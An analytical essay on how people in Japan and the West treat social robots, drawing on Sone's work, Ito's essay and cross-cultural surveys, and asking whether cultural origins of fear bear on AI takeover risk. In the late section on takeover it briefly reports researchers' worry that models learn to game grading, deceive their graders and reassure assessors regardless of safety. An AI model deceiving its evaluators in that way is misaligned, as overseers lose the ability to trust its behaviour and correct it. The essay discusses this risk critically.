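Double vision, in which a person clearly sees both the object and the character, can last for years outside a theater. Gray interviewed an elderly man in Tokyo who lives with his wife and SAKURA, a LOVOT, which is a small, needy robot designed purely for emotional connection. He had worried that he wouldn't be able to go on loving a robot, but four years later he could not imagine life without it. When Gray asked whether SAKURA had a heart or soul, he answered, "I feel it", and then explained that a computer creates this heart.

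Owners of Aibo robot dogs are in much the same position, and Gray mentions some who have looked after theirs for more than twenty years. They bought the machine, charge it and know what it is, but residents of a care home may not know. In his chapter on care, Sone points out that researchers who design robots for elderly people are aware that some users, depending on their health, may not fully understand what the robot is.

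Advanced dementia poses a serious difficulty for the theatrical account, because a person who has it may stroke Paro and take the mechanical seal for a live animal. She is treating it as a social being, but she hasn't agreed to a fiction and can't step out of it when she likes. In that case, the staff and relatives watching her are the ones with double vision. Sone compares real scenes of robot care with manga and anime on the same theme. Such stories may well help relatives make sense of what they see, but they are less help to a patient who doesn't know there is a story.

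The roboticist Michio Okada, known for deliberately weak robots that need people's help, had mixed feelings when he saw an old woman talking to a robot. His unease is understandable even if she was enjoying herself, because he knew she was talking to a machine and couldn't be sure that she knew it too.

Sone also calls the use of social robots in care "highly calculated". Designers build games and prompted conversations around the robot so that users adapt to it, which makes the exchange look more natural than it is. *Staging the Robot*, based on 14 months of fieldwork in Japanese and British laboratories in 2022 and 2023, describes a larger performance in which government, industry, media and academia present care robots as already reliable, safe and efficient, and often overlook the views of the people meant to use them.

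None of this shows that Paro does harm. According to research D'Cruz notes, the seal reduces patients' stress and improves their relations with carers. He also cites the American scholar Sherry Turkle's worry that people who grow used to robots will come to expect less from each other. Calming a patient is a real benefit even if she doesn't understand what the seal is, but we can't tell from measurements of stress whether it is right to let her misunderstand it.

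### A person behind the robot

OriHime is a small robot through which a person elsewhere can see, speak and gesture. It tests Sone's account from the opposite side, because people who talk to it really are talking to somebody. In a Tokyo café, about 90 people who cannot easily leave home because of disability, illness or caring duties use it to take orders, serve and chat with customers. They call themselves pilots. OryLab, which runs the café, tells visitors, "Our robots are not AI." Sone's chapter on these avatars, whose title includes the words "affect, and performance", appears under the heading "Blurring boundaries" in *The Future of Humans and Emotional Machines*, a collection edited by Giannoulis (2026).

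Ory Yoshifuji, who designed OriHime, relies on the audience's imagination much as a puppeteer does. In WORK MILL's *New Age of Avatars Expands the Way of Living*, he tells a master of traditional mechanical dolls that his team cut the robot's motors from 24 to 6. He says people can imagine the operator's intentions from a few rough movements, and that this feels closer to having the person nearby than realism would. Geminoid F has 12 degrees of freedom in its upper body, many of them in the face, and its audiences disagreed about whether anyone seemed to be there.

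So the café also relies on participatory spectatorship, but its customers have to imagine the real waiter operating the robot, while visitors to Bacarobo imagine a fictional comedian. The customers' likely mistake is to forget the waiter. Nene, a student who works in the Tokyo café from her home in Fukuoka, told grape Japan that some customers aren't used to talking to a robot. "I want them to talk to me like a normal person", she said.

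The match between one robot and one person is a convention of the café's staging. In *I am both here and there*, Barbareschi, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) worked with OriHime's pilots to develop a system that lets one disabled worker control several robots in the café in parallel. The pilot serving a customer at one table may therefore also be serving another table through a second robot.

Arrangements like these can't require Japanese tradition, because German schools use AV1, a similar avatar from a Norwegian start-up, to let housebound children attend class.

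### Companions, preachers and moral status

Sone's evidence bears most directly on how people treat robots as companions, which includes talking to them, taking them out and missing them when they break. Other people can make this easier, as the Robot Friendly project does in Japan. Its founder, Tomomi Ota, has lived with a Pepper robot since 2014. Owners wanted to take their robots to cafés but feared that other customers would object, so the project gives willing businesses a blue sticker saying that robots may come in. In Sone's terms, the sticker turns an ordinary shop into a setting where the robot has a role and the staff have agreed to go along with it.

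A further step is to give a robot a moral role, meaning a task that normally carries moral authority or responsibility, such as caring for the frail or preaching. Mindar, an android at Kodaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto, delivers sermons in the form of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. Sone, who spells the name "Minder", refers to the android's "theatricality" in his chapter title. The temple provides everything his mechanism requires: a solemn setting, a familiar role, and a congregation that has come to listen.

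People wrote Mindar's sermon, and the clergy chose to have a machine deliver it. If the teaching were bad, a worshipper would complain to the clergy. The staging can give a robot the role of preacher, but the temple is still responsible for what it preaches. Likewise, if a care robot gives a patient the wrong prompt, responsibility stays with people rather than the robot.

Moral status is a separate matter. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. The Tokyo man's love for SAKURA gives other people a reason not to kick the robot, but only for his sake. Anthropology News describes a Japanese debate about whether robots should have a right to recognition as legitimate members of society, and a worry that including them might come at the expense of other humans. The worry is reasonable, since people give up little by welcoming robots until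 doing so competes with someone's claim to work, care or citizenship.

Some scholars would reject the distinction between how a robot is treated socially and what status it has. In *From Interiority to Interaction*, Tamura proposes studying what machines already do in human relationships, including the roles they fill that people associate with personhood, rather than asking what they lack, such as consciousness. This approach has the merit of taking owners' attachments seriously, and it accurately describes how people often behave, since they seldom check whether something is conscious before greeting it.

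The proposal could miss whether an insult to a robot hurts anyone. Suppose that two identical OriHime robots stand on a café counter, one operated by Nene and the other by a program that produces the same replies. A customer who insults both treats them the same way, but only the insult to Nene's robot can hurt someone. Tamura could answer that the cases differ because Nene belongs to the network of relationships around her robot. But she makes the difference because she can be hurt, which is a fact about her inner life. Sone's evidence about settings, roles and audiences can explain why the customer might speak to both robots as if someone were there, but the customer would have to find out what operates each robot to know whether anyone is.

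## What the contrast implies about fear of AI takeover

Sone does not appear to have written about whether advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. His subject is performance, so anyone who draws a conclusion about AI takeover from his work is adding their own argument.

Sone comes closest to discussing fear of AI takeover in *Cultural Technologies*, the 2025 collection, where he and Savery argue that scientists and engineers frame robots and AI in terms that look culturally neutral but are "implicitly Western". Suppose an engineer defines a good assistant as one that carries out its owner's orders. The definition sounds technical, but it assumes that an assistant is a tool and that one person should command it. This criticism would apply to cheerful descriptions of AI as well as alarming ones, and it leaves open whether an AI system could overpower people.

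Shyldkrot (2025), a contributor to the collection, goes further. *I Am Going to Turn into Peter* argues that robots appear in Western culture either as servants or as approaching threats, and that exaggerated claims about machines surpassing people distract from the technology's political and social effects. The chapter examines deliberate glitches in two works by the theatre group Rimini Protokoll, from 2013 and 2018. A staged glitch may well teach an audience not to overrate the robot in front of it, but it is poor evidence about the AI systems that companies have built since.

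### Ito's argument from religion and slavery

The MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, by the Japanese technologist Joichi Ito, is the best-known attempt to explain Western fear of robots by culture, though it doesn't mention Sone. Ito recalls a meeting in the late 1980s at which a Japanese professor said Shinto had made it easy to introduce robots in Japan. The professor argued that if spirits live in rocks, tools and houses, then humans are not so special, and a robot doesn't offend anyone's idea of what humans are. He showed a picture of a factory robot with a cap and a name, which workers treated as a colleague. For contrast, he pointed to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed automated looms in the nineteenth century.

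Ito adds slavery as a second cause. People who enslave others on a large scale fear an uprising, and he wonders whether this fear is "almost uniquely Judeo-Christian" and now feeds the fear of robots. He draws on the historian Ibram X. Kendi, who describes how American colonists argued over whether converting slaves to Christianity would make them easier or harder to control. Ito writes that Japan had what one could call slavery, but never on an industrial scale.

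As an argument about AI takeover, this has three steps:

1. Western fear of machine takeover comes from a religion that sets humans above the rest of nature, and from the memory of mass slavery.
2. Japan has neither source, and the Japanese do not have the fear.
3. The fear therefore reflects Western culture and not a real danger.

Ito supports the first two steps, though he hedges somewhat about slavery. He doesn't quite take the third, but he leans towards it when he recommends thinking of "Extended Intelligence" instead of an artificial intelligence that threatens humanity. He proposes treating machines with more respect, so that people don't replace one oppressed class with another.

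The first step has some support. Čapek's robots are an exploited workforce, and his word for them recalls serfdom. But the Luddites are an awkward example, because Ito himself says that the looms were eliminating their jobs, which would have been reason enough to smash them whatever the Luddites believed about spirits. The robot in the cap may also have an economic explanation, since it is easier to be friendly to a machine that doesn't threaten your wages. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) points out that Japanese companies tended to retrain the workers whose jobs robots took over, whereas American companies more often dismissed them.

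Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) develop the religious argument more fully in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*. They trace Western attitudes to the medieval "great chain of being", which ranked everything from rocks up through plants, animals and humans to angels and God. They argue that people who place humans near the top will see a clever machine as an outsider and a rival, and add that Asians encounter more machines. But they accept that the comparative studies conflict, and that it may not be easy to say whether Eastern cultures like machines more than Western ones do.

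### Surveys and experiments on robots

The second step is a claim about what people feel, so researchers can test it. In the study that Kureha discusses, MacDorman and colleagues compared 479 staff at Indiana University with 237 at Osaka University. The participants answered a questionnaire about robots and people, and took two timed sorting tests. In these tests, a person sorts pictures or words by pressing one of two keys, and is faster when the person already associates the things that share a key. Both tests used silhouettes of robots and humans. One combined these with pleasant and unpleasant words, and the other with silhouettes of weapons and harmless objects.

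The Japanese answers were a little more favourable to robots. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), Japanese men averaged −1.76 and American men −2.23, so both groups clearly preferred people. In the test with pleasant words, both groups had the same average score and associated pleasantness more with humans.

The weapons test bears more directly on takeover. Both groups associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans, and the association was stronger among the Americans. When asked directly, however, both groups said that people were more threatening than robots, and the American men said so by a wider margin. MacDorman and colleagues suggest that violent crime in the United States may explain the answers about people. They also note that the United States had funded military robots, while Japan had invested heavily in social ones. If that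 explains the weapons test, the Americans were partly responding to what their own country was building, and we don't need the Bible or the slave trade to explain the result.

Besides the narrow sample that Kureha warned about, the two groups were poorly matched by gender, since 95% of the Japanese participants were men, compared with 52% of the Americans. A timed test can also pick up associations that people have absorbed from their culture without agreeing with them. Still, the researchers found the similarities more striking than the differences. In earlier interviews, Japanese robot researchers had often cited Shinto animism to explain their country's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing in it.

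Another experiment partly contradicted the stereotype. Strachan (2014), in *When it comes to robots, Australians are more trusting than Japanese*, describes how 111 people in Sydney and Tokyo met Geminoid F, the android from *Sayonara*. The android asked them to move a box and touch its hand, and they could ask it questions. The Australians liked it significantly more than the Japanese did, both before and after the meeting, and asked it more questions, including what it dreamed about. But they also rated it as significantly less safe, so "more trusting" describes them only loosely. Because people can like a robot more and still feel less safe near it, a survey about affection for robots can't establish who is afraid of them.

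*Robot and ukiyo-e* (Sakura, 2021) surveys earlier comparisons. Most found no significant cultural difference in dislike of robots or attachment to them, and a few found slightly more dislike in Japan. Brødsgaard relies on this survey when she writes that no quantitative study has shown a significant difference. Her claim is too strong, because MacDorman and colleagues found several small but significant differences, and the Sydney and Tokyo participants also differed. However, the differences don't consistently support Ito's view. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 50 studies which suggests that people in Japan and Korea see robots less positively than people in countries such as the United States, Australia and France, despite having more contact with them.

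### Surveys and experiments on AI

Much of the present worry about takeover concerns software, which needs no body, so feelings about androids are an uncertain guide to it. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, in which 28% of Japanese adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50% of Americans. Results from some of the other countries make this gap look like weaker evidence for the familiar contrast than it does on its own.

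| Country | More concerned (%) | Equally concerned and excited (%) | More excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 |
| France | 35 | 49 | 15 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 |
| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 |

Germans gave almost the same answers as the Japanese. The gap between Germany and the United States is 21 points, nearly as wide as the gap between Japan and the United States, so there is no single Western attitude for Japan to differ from. Israel is a particular problem for explanations based on "Judeo-Christian" religion, because Israelis were less often worried than the Japanese and more often excited than anyone else in the survey. Ito's theory about slavery doesn't explain the results any better. Brazil, with its long history of plantation slavery, fits the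 theory, with 48% mainly concerned, but the figure is 47% in Greece, which has no such history.

In Japan, 53% of adults said they had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share of any country surveyed, so ignorance does not explain the Japanese calm either. Differences of a few points mean little, though, because Pew interviewed people in Japan by telephone while Americans could answer online, and people sometimes answer a live interviewer differently. More importantly, Pew asked about AI in daily life. A respondent may have been thinking about jobs or faked videos, and someone who enjoys using a chatbot may still expect a later system to be dangerous.

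The clearest difference between Japan and a Western country is in how people behaved in an experiment. Karpus and colleagues recruited 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study. Each person played one round of a game for money against either a human or an AI agent. In one game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player to decide the outcome. The second player could then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The other game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time and each is tempted to exploit the other's cooperation.

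The Americans cooperated significantly less with AI agents than with humans, while the Japanese cooperated about equally with both. The researchers had expected people in both countries to exploit the machines, though perhaps less in Japan. The Americans also felt bad about exploiting a human but not a machine, while the Japanese felt similarly about exploiting either.

This supports the half of Ito's account that says Westerners think they may use a machine however they like. It does not show that they fear the machine, and cheating an opponent without guilt does not suggest fear. The researchers collected the Japanese results in the summer of 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, and told participants only that the agent was being developed to reason like a human.

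Sakura comes closest to saying that the Japanese lack the fear of AI takeover itself. Sakura writes that predictions that AI will dominate humanity, and arguments that it could cause human extinction, do not seem to have had "as much resonance" in Japan as in the West. Sakura gives this as an impression, in a study that compared pictures of people and robots. The study searched Google Images with matching English and Japanese keywords and kept the first 100 relevant results from each search. In the first English set, 39 pictures showed a person and a robot face to face and 12 showed them looking in the same direction. In the Japanese set, the numbers were 12 and 21.

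Sakura interprets the shared gaze as a sign of companionship, comparing it with Japanese prints of mothers and children looking at something together. The interpretation is appealing, but websites chose which pictures to publish, so the pictures are evidence of how robots are portrayed, as stories are, rather than of how people feel about them. Sakura also allows that Western hostility to robots may have caused the difference in the pictures, rather than resulting from a different view of human relationships.

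### From the origin of a fear to the size of a danger

Even if the first two steps of the argument were true, the third wouldn't follow. It commits what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. For example, Japanese parents have long told children about *kappa*, river creatures that drag swimmers under the water. A child who stays out of the river because of the *kappa* is right that the river is dangerous, even though *kappa* don't exist.

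The origin of a fear matters if the person has no other grounds for it. Someone who expects a machine takeover only because of *The Terminator* or the Frankenstein narrative should, on noticing this, drop the expectation or look for a better reason. Whether to treat AI takeover as a serious risk then depends on whether there are better reasons.

The researchers who now warn of takeover base their concern on how developers train AI models and how the models behave. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, regards AI takeover as a serious possibility. A common worry is that models may learn to game the grading, because training rewards them for high scores and not for helping people. A model that learns to score well by helping and one that learns to do so by deceiving its graders may look the same while the graders are watching. The difference would matter a great deal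 once the model was capable enough to act without the graders.

These researchers may be wrong about the risk, but to show that, a critic would have to argue that training doesn't have this effect, that developers can detect and correct it, or that such a model could not do much harm. The history of Christianity has no bearing on any of these points, and researchers in Osaka and Toronto can test them on the same models.

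A better argument from culture is that it affects how experts read ambiguous evidence. A researcher who grew up on films about rebellious machines might mistake a model's error for a plot, which is a good reason to have people from different backgrounds examine the same evidence. That doesn't mean they would find less danger, since someone who grew up on *Astro Boy* might equally dismiss a real plot as a harmless mistake.

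Sone's account also gives no reason to take comfort from Japanese attitudes to robots. If comics, expos and company demonstrations taught the Japanese to expect friendly machines, their calm is as much a product of culture as Western alarm is, and isn't based on evidence about what an advanced AI system would do if nobody could stop it. Sone doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from what he says.

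Yam and colleagues distinguish realistic threats, such as losing a job, from symbolic threats to people's sense of being unique. Believing that humans are nothing special might well spare a person the symbolic threat but not the realistic one, and a takeover would be a realistic threat to people of every religion.

In both Sydney and Tokyo, people felt safer with Geminoid F after they had met it. Mari Velonaki, who led the research, explained that they had realised the android could not do any damage. Their fear, wherever it came from, eased when they learned a fact about the machine. Meeting an android that can barely move can show people that it is harmless. Talking to an AI model is much less informative, because the model may have learned to please whoever is assessing it, and would then be reassuring whether or not it was safe.

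### Trust, design and governance

The contrast is more useful for answering questions about people, such as whom they trust to control AI, than questions about danger. According to Poushter and colleagues, 41% of Japanese adults trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, 39% do not, and 21% are unsure. In Germany, where people are about as worried about AI as in Japan, 70% trust their country to do so. The Japanese government would therefore be wrong to take low concern as approval of its AI policy, and a company would be wrong to take an affinity for robots as consent to any particular product.

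Designers can use such comparisons more directly. In *Philosophy*, a summary from LMU Munich, where he works, Jurgis Karpus conjectures that driverless taxis could catch on in Tokyo well before they do in Berlin, London or New York if the Japanese extend to robots the respect they show each other. The reasoning is that a driverless taxi has to merge into traffic, which it can't do if human drivers always push in front because they know it will brake. Katsumi Watanabe, who worked on the same study, also compares Japanese and Australian participants. According to NCM, the Melbourne museum that interviewed him for *When Robots Reveal What We Are* (2026), they differ strikingly in the expectations they project onto machines, which affects how designers should build and introduce robots.

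This sort of research can also help companies take advantage of people. When a driver politely lets the taxi in, the taxi's owner benefits. If Japanese customers feel guilty about disappointing a machine, a company could use that guilt to keep them paying for it. Westerners can have such feelings too. The MIT Media Lab essay describes an American military officer who called off a test in which a legged robot was clearing mines, because he thought the test was inhumane. People who sell robots also have reason to praise Japanese receptiveness. Ishiguro told Fortune (2026) that Japan is "the ideal place" to start really using robots in society.

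In governance, the contrast helps officials and engineers identify assumptions they might otherwise take for granted. Sone and Savery are right that a standard can look neutral but reflect one culture's idea of what a machine is for. People who write rules for care robots have to decide whether a robot may act as a companion, who may consent to it, and what it may replace. People from different countries can reasonably disagree about all of these.

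Japanese views of robots also rest on assumptions. MacDorman and colleagues report that some planners in Japan preferred using robots in elderly care to admitting large numbers of foreign care workers. That preference is about immigration as well as technology, and a regulator who adopted the Japanese view to correct the Western one would be adopting that preference too. Regulators who disagree about such choices can still agree on how to test whether an AI model deceives the people who evaluate it, and on what to do with a model that fails the test.
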